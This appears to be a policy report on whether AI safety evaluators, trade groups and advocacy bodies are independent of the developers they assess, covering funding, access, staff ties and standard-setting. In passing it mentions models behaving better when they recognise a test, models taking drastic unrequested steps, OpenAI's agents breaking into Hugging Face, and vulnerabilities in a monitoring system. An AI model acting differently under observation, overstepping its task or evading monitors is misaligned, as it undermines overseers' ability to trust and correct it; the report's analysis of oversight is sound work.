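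A group of developers can be wrong more often when the one with the most accurate test decides first. If the first developer's test is slightly more accurate than the others, the second developer copies its decision even when its own test gives a different result, and so do all the others. With accuracies close to 75%, the whole group is then right about 75% of the time. If the first developer's test is slightly less accurate, the second developer relies on its own result. Later developers can then learn from two test results, and the group ends up with the right answer about 87% of the time. In AI safety, the best-equipped companies often publish first, which is the less favourable order.

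Cascades are easy to break, because even a long one depends on a few early results. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single public test result can make the next developer consult its own test again. The chance that a run of 1,000 decisions ends in the correct cascade rises from 81% to 86% with an average of one public result, and to 98% with ten.

This repair depends on developers continuing to run tests. In the model, tests are free, but a real developer has no reason to pay for one if it expects to follow the others whatever the result. When a public warning arrives, the developer will have no results of its own to compare it with.

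### Borrowed thresholds, tests and evaluators

Thresholds are the easiest part of a safety framework to borrow because they are only a few sentences long. But each threshold depends on a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and what they currently lack. Asking whether a model could help someone with basic scientific training is reasonable for a general chatbot, but a company selling a laboratory assistant to professional biologists needs to ask a different question, and it probably needs a biologist on staff to recognise this.

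Even a well-chosen threshold becomes less useful when the tests behind it stop working. Anthropic kept running its quick tests of biological knowledge on new models, and so learned that they could no longer support a claim of low risk. An organisation that had adopted Anthropic's threshold and its earlier reassuring conclusion would have had no results of its own that gave it reason to doubt either.

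Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, released as open-source software in October 2025, shows how much maintenance a shared test needs. It uses one AI model to put the model under test through simulated conversations and another to score the tested model's behaviour. Three months later, *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the existing ones more realistic, because many capable models behave better when they recognise a test. The greater realism roughly halved how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. An organisation still using the October version may therefore get results that are too reassuring.

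The update also made some scores harder to interpret. With the more realistic scenarios, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models had missed them. Anyone who compared only the scores might have thought the new version showed the models were safer.

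Sharing a tool like this still has large benefits. Anthropic reports that a researcher can use Petri to test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. Organisations that could not have built the tool can therefore do this kind of testing, and users can contribute scenarios that its makers overlooked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models would sabotage AI research. An organisation with its own researchers can borrow the tool and still choose what to test and interpret the results itself.

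In May 2026 Anthropic handed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that the industry would regard Petri's results as neutral. The transfer should keep future versions out of any one developer's control. But organisations that all run the standard scenarios will still miss the same problems, no matter who maintains Petri.

Petri's users also have to choose a judge, and many of the strongest candidates are leading developers' models. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested how this choice affects grades. They had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write 3,000 messages in simulated mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations, and had each model grade all of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own messages an average of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two models gave the same messages 3.16. The OpenAI and Anthropic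 models graded their own messages slightly lower than the other models did, so judges do not always favour their own output.

The judges differed most on some of the questions that matter most for safety. When the simulated user was in crisis, Gemini marked 9.7% of the replies as failures and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. A company that relied on Gemini alone would have seen less than a third as many problems as one that relied on Claude. Averaging the three judges would have helped only partly, because Gemini's ratings would have made the average more lenient. The evidence about which judge was right is much more limited, because it comes from one psychologist who had helped design the test and rated 173 of the messages. The Keemans were also presenting their own judge model.

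A judge model run by another company may also become unavailable. Keeman and Keeman planned to use a preview version of Google's model, but Google allowed only about 8.5 requests a minute, so they had to replace it before collecting any data. A small developer that had built its whole testing programme around that model would have faced the same problem shortly before a release.

### A capacity inventory

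Outsiders rarely see an organisation losing its ability to assess for itself, but they can often find out how much of that ability remains. They can answer many of the questions below from job advertisements, published tests and past reports, and the organisation can answer the rest.

| Capacity | Question to ask | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Who designs the tests and interprets the results? | Staff mainly summarise other organisations' reports |
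| Access | Can they test the version that customers will use? | They rely on the system card or a public chat window |
| Computing power | Can they repeat the main tests after every major change? | They tested once, before the first release |
| Own tests | Which tests did they write or substantially change in the past year? | They run a shared tool on its standard settings |
| Authority to delay a release | Who can hold a release back, and has anyone done so? | The safety staff can only give advice |
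| Findings nobody else had | Which problem did they report first? | Every finding already appears in a leading developer's report |

The access line needs a stricter standard for an outside evaluator of a leading developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one that relies on deep, secure access to non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own staff doing similar work. Nonprofits have no releases to delay, so for them the fifth question becomes whether staff can publish criticism without approval from a funder or member company.

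It helps to fill in the table for both today and two years ago. A company that had four testers then and has none now is losing capacity, even if its published policy has become longer. The last line deserves the most weight, because an organisation can hire specialists and buy computing time without using them to question anything. An empty last line is harder to interpret, because the organisation may be new or the models it examined may have had no serious faults. An outsider should therefore also ask for test results that the organisation expected to be good but that turned out badly.

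How many lines an organisation needs good answers on depends on what it claims. The Midas Project found the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework by reading public documents closely, which required neither special access nor much computing power. An organisation that claims a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon needs good answers on almost every line.

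## First check: an evaluator's money, access, staff and right to publish

This check is meant to show what an evaluator would lose by publishing a finding that a leading developer disliked. It might lose a fee, a grant or access to unreleased models, and its researchers might lose the chance of a job at the developer. Most evaluators publish a list of donors and a staff page, so an outsider can do much of this check in an afternoon.

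| Tie | What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Who pays, how much, and what share of the budget that is; whether any funder owns part of a developer the evaluator assesses | Funding page, grant databases, tax filings |
| Access and credits | Which models, computing credits and internal records the developer supplies free, and how quickly it could withdraw them | Partnership page, methods section of past reports |
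| Staff | Who came from the developer, who left to join it, who owns its shares, who has close relatives there | Staff and board pages, professional profiles |
| Publication | Who may edit, delay or block a report, and whether readers can tell that something is missing | The agreement with the developer, opening pages of past reports |

For each entry in the table, the outsider then asks how much the developer, or somebody with a stake in it, could take away, and how easily the evaluator could replace what was lost. A donor who provides half of an evaluator's budget has far more leverage over it than one who provides 2%, so the outsider needs amounts as well as names. *Funders*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, is a good model because it gives the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more. Its entries for Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, add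 up to about $26 million between March and October 2026.

An evaluator's savings matter too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article by itbb, reports that revenue at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The tax filing doesn't identify the donors, and a gap between large grants could explain the fall. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had assets of $6.5 million, enough for about two more years. Reserves of that size let an evaluator risk annoying a donor, which it probably couldn't do with only three months' money.

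### Standards of independence

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, a developer must describe how input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to develop or release a model. The results of independent external evaluations do not count as such input, so being outside the company is not enough to make an evaluator independent. Few people would call a consultant who advises a developer on its safety framework independent when the same framework comes up for review. The chapter assumes that it will bind only about 5 to 15 companies, which leaves out most of the smaller developers that follow them.

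Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers a test that an outsider can apply more directly: evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on equity is easy to apply, at least to the evaluator itself. Dependence is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree, as Anthropic's own arrangements show. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A fee that is trivial for a large consulting firm could be half the income of a nonprofit with ten staff. An outsider should also ask whether a consulting firm sells services built on the developer's models, since that business may be worth far more to it than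 the evaluation.

Evaluators disagree about whether to charge AI companies. METR takes no fees from them, whereas Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in established industries. Under either policy, an evaluator has to keep its funders, whether they are customers or donors.

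The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has published minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these conditions cover model access, contingent compensation and recusal. Compensation is contingent when its amount or payment depends on the result, which gives the evaluator a direct reason to find what the customer wants. Recusal keeps a person with a conflict of interest out of the assessment, which helps when one researcher has the conflict but not when the whole organisation depends on the same funder or the same developer's goodwill.

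*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes further safeguards, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor in either direction. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. People from AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it, so evaluators had a large part in drafting the rules by which others would judge them. This is less worrying because the rules are not easy on evaluators. Cooling-off periods would make them wait to hire people who have just left a developer, and those people usually know the most about its systems.

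### Who runs and funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies part of this check to the whole industry. The researchers traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so average just over two per system card.

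The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some received money from developers they had helped to evaluate. Their funding came from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some concentration is expected, because foundations don't choose grantees at random and any small technical field will have a few main backers. But shared funders can still lower the effective number of assessors, even if no evaluator has ties to the developer.

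The 68% is hard to interpret. A developer should test its own models a great deal, yet a company that ran a hundred internal tests and commissioned ten excellent outside ones would score worse on this measure than a company that ran two of each. A simple count also gives a short automated test the same weight as a month-long investigation. Other gaps probably make the picture look better than it is. The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses any undisclosed payment from a developer. It also misses any outside test that a developer left out of its system card.

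*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the ties of members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had published an open letter asking AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds METR lists among its supporters. Bak-Coleman traces much of the network to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes.

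These links are better evidence of what evaluators have in common than of whether any of them goes easy on a company. People with the same background and funders may all look hard for signs that an AI system could escape human control and give less attention to how an ordinary product treats its users. Someone who wants a second opinion on METR's work would therefore learn more from an evaluator outside this network.

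### The allegations about METR

METR became a public controversy in September 2026. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that Amodei's essay calling for outside evaluators had named METR as a suitable one. Two days after the essay appeared, Bass (2026), a newsletter writer, alleged on X that METR was on Anthropic's payroll and could not afford to harm the company. According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares into a foundation called Good Ventures, which finances much of the AI safety field, including organisations that fund METR. Bass argued that if Anthropic failed, those organisations would fail too and METR would lose its income.

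The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos said it had not checked whether the allegation was true. Readers can check much of it using only arithmetic and METR's website.

Bass valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which raised money in May at a $965 billion valuation. At that valuation, 0.8% is worth about $7.7 billion, so the figure Bass gave as a minimum is the most the shares could be worth. Moskovitz confirmed that the foundation owned Anthropic shares and said they brought no personal benefit. Bass also claimed that the shares made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups private companies into general categories, so readers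 can't check the claim against it.

The link between Good Ventures and METR is weaker still. On its website, METR thanks more than a dozen foundations, funds and individual donors, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker through which most of Good Ventures' AI money flows. The list is incomplete and has no amounts, so either may still have given money. METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and itbb reports that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave that nonprofit about $1.5 million in 2022. Since then, according to itbb, METR has deliberately looked for money elsewhere.

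METR's donor list does link it more directly to an Anthropic investor. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backs that fund, and itbb reports that he also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. How much this matters depends on the size of the grants, which METR doesn't disclose. A few hundred thousand dollars would be trivial next to the roughly $71 million in new commitments METR announced in August 2026 for the preceding six months.

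Protos changed even that number, doubling it to get "annualized funding commitments of $142M". METR's *Updates* doesn't contain the doubled figure or suggest that METR expected to raise the same amount again in the next six months. Critics' figures need the same care, even when they seem well researched. For example, itbb first gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017, then gives the same sum as its spending on all causes since 2011. They can't both be right, so anyone using the number should check the grantmaker's own database.

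The personal ties in the allegation are real but indirect. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. According to itbb, there is no evidence that these ties have influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but also no mechanism to prevent it. The ties are relevant to METR only to the extent that Coefficient Giving's money reaches it.

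METR says it takes no funding from AI companies. Protos adds that METR, under its conflict-of-interest policy, has never accepted payment for an assessment that identifies a company. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That rule is stricter than it used to be. Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current wording doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares in a developer, so an outsider could reasonably ask METR about them.

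### What METR could lose

METR depends on AI developers less for money than for access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it model access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but does not publish their value. With $71 million in funding commitments, it could presumably pay for many of them itself.

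METR could not use money to replace its access to Anthropic. In October 2026 six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Protos describes the agreement as lasting eight weeks. A short agreement lets the developer end access by declining to renew, without having to explain a cancellation. METR is better placed than an evaluator that works with only one company, since it would still have access to other developers if Anthropic shut it out. But those developers would also be watching how METR had treated Anthropic.

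So far, staff have moved only from AI developers to METR. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that Joe Benton had just joined from Anthropic and that Josh Engels came from DeepMind. Former employees bring knowledge that METR could hardly get otherwise, and they may know where to look for weaknesses. They may also have shares in their former employer, friends there and old loyalties. The most useful questions are whether Benton works on assessments of Anthropic, how long the gap was after he left, and what happened to any Anthropic shares he had. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it hasn't been able to remove, so the answers should appear there if they reveal such a conflict.

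Anthropic has said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's stated reason for keeping some things private is sensible, because details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But a developer can use the same power to remove details that are merely embarrassing. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that contracts between developers and evaluators are rarely public and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Readers should therefore check whether the report states how much the developer removed and whether the evaluator thinks the missing material would change its conclusion. If a report doesn't mention redactions, there may have been none, or the evaluator may have agreed not to mention them.

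METR has a good deal to lose by upsetting Anthropic, nearly all of it access, but it has still criticised the company. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) wrote that a survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

How much weight that criticism deserves depends on what METR is under pressure to say. Bass accused METR's backers of needing Anthropic to prosper and of profiting from public alarm about AI, two interests that could conflict. Such backers might welcome an alarming report about AI in general, or one concluding that a model was dangerous but that Anthropic had it under control. A finding that Anthropic's evidence was weak and badly counted would serve neither interest, so it is better evidence of METR's independence than a warning about AI risk would be.

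METR also has a stake that wouldn't appear in a list of its donors. It introduced the idea of safety frameworks, so when it reviews a company's work under one, it is partly judging its own idea. That gives it a reason to want the approach to look workable, but also the knowledge to recognize when a company is complying only superficially.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on people inside the company who will explain the systems and answer awkward questions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they examined the incident.

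Balesni and Korbak both said that OpenAI had linked their dismissal to outside evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, Balesni recalled being told in the exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because Balesni had talked too much to third-party safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets and denied it. Korbak recalled being told the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason, that Wang had accessed an executive's email. Wang said the access dated from earlier work and the IT department had never removed it.

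OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written, including that it keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

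Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right, because the accounts conflict and OpenAI has not published the details of any violation. The Wall Street Journal, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, first reported the case as an alleged leak of confidential information to a safety organisation, and an employer may legitimately dismiss people for that. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak gave OpenAI's stated reason but suspected that the real cause was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

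For this check, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than OpenAI's motive. An engineer who has read these posts may hesitate to tell METR about a failed test. METR could then learn less even if it kept its desks, tokens and contract. The three former employees asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Any developer could publish such rules. An outsider can ask whether they exist and whether they protect an employee who gives an evaluator bad news in good faith.

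Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. By late October, it had not clearly done so. On October 22, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities. Much of that work may have happened before the dispute became public, so it is only weak evidence that OpenAI will keep allowing such tests. METR's silence about the dismissals could be due to a confidentiality agreement, a lack of knowledge, or a wish to protect its access.

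### A rater with ties to the company it marks down

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers on how they manage risk, has closer documented ties to Anthropic than METR does. According to itbb, SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its technical projects, including its ratings method. Itbb also found no published conflict-of-interest policy to reassure readers. On the checklist, SaferAI would look exposed on money and staff.

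Yet SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's rating. It counts three downgrades, although the scores in the article show only two, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. An organisation that only protected its funder's investment would be unlikely to have lowered the rating at all. The ratings cover twelve companies and 65 criteria, and SaferAI publishes the method, so critics can examine the reasons for each score.

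The downgrades don't rule out every kind of influence, because a company's score can fall while it keeps its lead, and Anthropic has consistently ranked first. If advice from an Anthropic researcher had tilted the criteria towards things Anthropic does well, the results would look roughly like this. They would look the same if Anthropic managed risk better than its rivals but had recently become worse at it. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider could reweight the criteria, or remove any that closely track Anthropic's own framework, and see whether the order changes.

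Itbb rightly argues that SaferAI should disclose its conflicts however critical its ratings are, because readers cannot judge a favourable score without knowing who might have wanted it. But disclosure shows only that SaferAI is exposed to pressure, not that it defers to Anthropic. An organisation with Tallinn's money and an Anthropic adviser can still examine the evidence and give Anthropic a low rating, while a nonprofit with no ties to any developer can copy Anthropic's conclusions because nobody on its staff can test them.

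## Second check: who decides the position of an association or advocacy group

A trade association or advocacy group can depend on one company's money, just as an evaluator can, but it also has to combine many members' views into a single position. The rules it uses to do this affect the position it reaches, and groups rarely explain them when they publish.

Suppose six AI companies form an association and want to recommend a minimum period of outside testing before a new model's release. The longest periods they would accept are 0, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 weeks. If each company has a veto, the association can't recommend any testing, because one company refuses. If four votes are enough, it can recommend three weeks. But if the company that prefers two weeks writes the first draft, five members will accept it, and those who wanted longer may decide that further negotiation isn't worth the trouble.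 The association's position could therefore be no testing, two weeks or three weeks, depending on its voting rule and who writes the first draft, even if no company changes its mind.

When votes are proportional to dues, a large member can have more influence than its share suggests. Suppose one company has 10% of the votes and ninety small firms have 1% each. If each small firm is equally likely to vote either way, a motion that the large company supports passes about 83% of the time. If the large company has 40% of the votes and sixty small firms share the rest, the motions it supports pass practically every time. Small members with a strong common interest could still outvote it, but they would first have to notice the issue and organise.

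An outsider should find out how the group allots votes, who writes its drafts and who can block them. The largest funder's share of income matters too, because a company without a vote can still threaten to stop paying. It also helps if the group publishes dissent. A legislator can learn where six companies stand from a statement that four support and two named companies oppose, but a vague statement from all six may include only the points that none of them objected to.

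### The App Association and Apple

The App Association, a Washington trade group, says it speaks for small app developers. Bloomberg reported in September 2022 that more than half of its money came from Apple, which was not a member. The association confirmed this but said it was not beholden to Apple. Former employees told Bloomberg that Apple's share was much higher and that Apple played a dominant role in shaping the group's positions.

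Apple and app developers want many of the same things, so the most useful evidence comes from issues that divide them. One was the Open App Markets Act, a Senate bill that would have stopped Apple from making developers use its payment system, on which it charged a commission. The association opposed the bill. It argued that small developers benefit from a secure store that customers trust, and some of its members may well have agreed. To judge whether the position came from the members, an outsider would need to know whether they voted on it or heard about it only after the staff had decided.

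### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has no small members to represent. According to its list of announcements, Amazon and Meta joined the four founding companies in May 2024. Its 2025 annual report still names only those six.

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out conditions that exclude most companies that trail the leading developers. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. These conditions are sensible, since an association that admitted any company that paid could improve the reputation of companies that do no testing. But when members agree that frontier models are risky and that companies should publish safety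 frameworks, they are repeating what they had to accept in order to join.

The forum has little revenue for an organisation with such rich members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, but doesn't break it down by company. If all six paid equally in 2025, each gave about $500,000. That amount is negligible for any of them, but the forum would lose a sixth of its income if one left. New members commit to at least three years of financial support, which makes a sudden threat to leave less credible.

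Each member company has one of the six board seats, so none has a majority. The directors may still not vote independently of one another, because Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. At least four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. Technical experts contribute through working groups, and the group on biological risks includes people from outside the member companies. Neither the annual report nor the membership page explains how the board votes or whether one company can block a publication.

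When the founders launched the forum in 2023, they promised an advisory board with a "plurality of backgrounds and perspectives", according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. The annual report lists the six company directors but no advisory board. Members of such a board could have objected in public, even if the board had little power.

The forum has also gained influence over outside researchers. In 2025 it took over the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme financed by its founding members and several philanthropists, after the nonprofit that ran the fund announced it was closing. That November it awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Under the first check, the forum therefore counts as one of those researchers' funders.

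### When the forum thinks outside assessment is appropriate

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a report on third-party assessments that describes three jobs for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, examine the model with their own methods, or join the developer's effort as extra experts. Outsiders need to choose their own methods to have a good chance of catching a hazard that the developer's tests cannot detect. Extra experts may greatly improve the developer's assessment, but they don't produce a separate one.

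According to the report, outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a dangerous capability threshold, when a developer is using a new kind of safeguard, or when testing requires specialised or classified knowledge. The report suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, which leaves scarce evaluators free to assess the models that seem most dangerous. But the developer's own tests usually determine how far a model seems to be from a threshold. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer will underestimate both the danger and the need for outside checking.

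The developer keeps control in other ways too. The report says that outside assessments can complement internal processes but not replace them, and that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". It also allows sufficiently independent teams inside the company to do the open-ended testing. A smaller developer could therefore cite the report in support of third-party assessment without giving any outsider access to its models.

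Much of the technical advice is good, such as the report's warning not to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But the report covers practices that members have "used or considered", so a reader can't tell whether all six companies follow a practice or only one has thought about it. It acknowledges that members often differ in their aims and methods but doesn't name who disagrees with whom. The six companies seem to have settled on permissive wording they could all accept. That wording shows the least they would agree to, but very little about what any one of them thinks is adequate.

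Anthropic has since gone well beyond the report by letting METR employees work in its offices. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that frontier developers also face a White House deadline of December 31 to hire external auditors. A follower that still relies on the 2025 report is using a weaker standard than its authors' companies now face.

### Who wrote the first draft

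The forum's newest standard began with a dispute between two of its members. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic described the flaw as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

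Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks at the start of July. The scale would add up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. A technique that works on only one vulnerability would score zero for breadth. That suited Anthropic, which had just called a jailbreak narrow, although a technique that works everywhere is more dangerous.

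The Frontier Model Forum released its own jailbreak rating scale in November, and Ferreira (2026) covered it on the 10th in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, lists four headings: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These are the headings from Anthropic's earlier draft, with three of them reworded, but the announcement doesn't mention that draft.

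The association may not have simply adopted one member's position, because Anthropic's July draft may already have been a compromise when Anthropic published it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was already developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the draft also credits feedback from the government. Amazon's researchers had helped to expose the flaw, so Amazon had some reason to resist a scale that made such flaws look minor. Earlier versions, with each company's proposed changes, would show whether the draft was a compromise. Comparing the two published texts, which belongs to the next check, can't show who persuaded whom before July.

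The November announcement includes supportive statements from every member except Meta. Meta may have objected, or it may not have supplied a statement; a public record of dissent would show which. Outsiders can comment on the scale until December 21, 2026, and the forum will then review their comments "in consultation with our members". If it publishes the comments and its reasons for rejecting any, readers can judge how much influence outsiders had.

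### A standards body still under negotiation

The standards organisation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning gives outsiders a rare chance to compare the founders' original positions with the result. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the companies' leaders wanted different forms of oversight. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, starting with voluntary reviews, and Altman favoured an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

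By September the companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which The Information expected to start by early 2027. The plan looks most like Hassabis's proposal, but without the federal supervision he asked for. No founder seems to have got everything he wanted. This suggests bargaining, although the companies may also have settled for what they could set up without Congress.

The planned authority would set benchmarks for the safety commitments its three founders have already made, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If smaller developers later adopt those benchmarks, they will be following commitments they had no vote on. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so even some large companies may stay out.

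Companies can instead share control by having an outside organization govern the group. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation to develop common technical formats for AI agents, and put the Linux Foundation, an established software nonprofit, in charge of its governance. OpenAI says this prevents any one company from controlling the standards, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Block Form Agentic AI Foundation*. An outside organization helps most when it also decides who may vote. Agreeing on technical formats is also easier than agreeing on when a model is too dangerous to release.

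### Anthropic and Public First Action

Public First Action is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and funds three super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs, and that money must have come from other donors, whom it won't name.

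The group had raised at least $25.5 million, so Anthropic had provided at most 78% of the total, and possibly far less. The condition on the gift limits how the group can spend Anthropic's money, but not how much the group depends on that money. If the group pays its policy staff with Anthropic's money, it can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Six people had also given directly to the super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. The largest of these donors, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that the aim was to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Donors often choose groups that already agree with them. Public First Action says its purpose is to promote the public's demand for AI safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation are "trying to buy". It declined to discuss its donors.

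None of this establishes whether Anthropic influences the group's positions. The group's choice of candidates won't reveal much either, since Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* notes that both Public First Action and its main opponent, Leading the Future, endorsed Representative Josh Gottheimer. A better test would be the group's position on a bill where Anthropic wanted weaker rules than most AI safety supporters did. The group could help by publishing who approves its positions and whether Anthropic sees them first.

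### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC that has mostly opposed state regulation of AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given it $25 million, and the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have given $25 million each. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that it doesn't direct the group. According to OpenAI, Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, advised on setting up the group but is no longer involved.

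Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit that Leading the Future funds, gave a different account. In messages to Transformer, reported in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, he named OpenAI as one of four funders and wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the super PAC's two leaders. Leading the Future replied that it had never received money from OpenAI and that those two leaders, Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, made every decision. The accounts are easier to reconcile if Leamer was counting Brockman's gift as OpenAI's. The denials about money would then be accurate, but it would still be unclear who has a say.

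OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits, and suggested that it and New York's RAISE Act could be models for federal law. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, although it had spent millions against that law's sponsor. Another group with backing from Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both measures. The group's recent positions are therefore some evidence that influence doesn't simply follow the size of donations, since the investors should have prevailed if it did.

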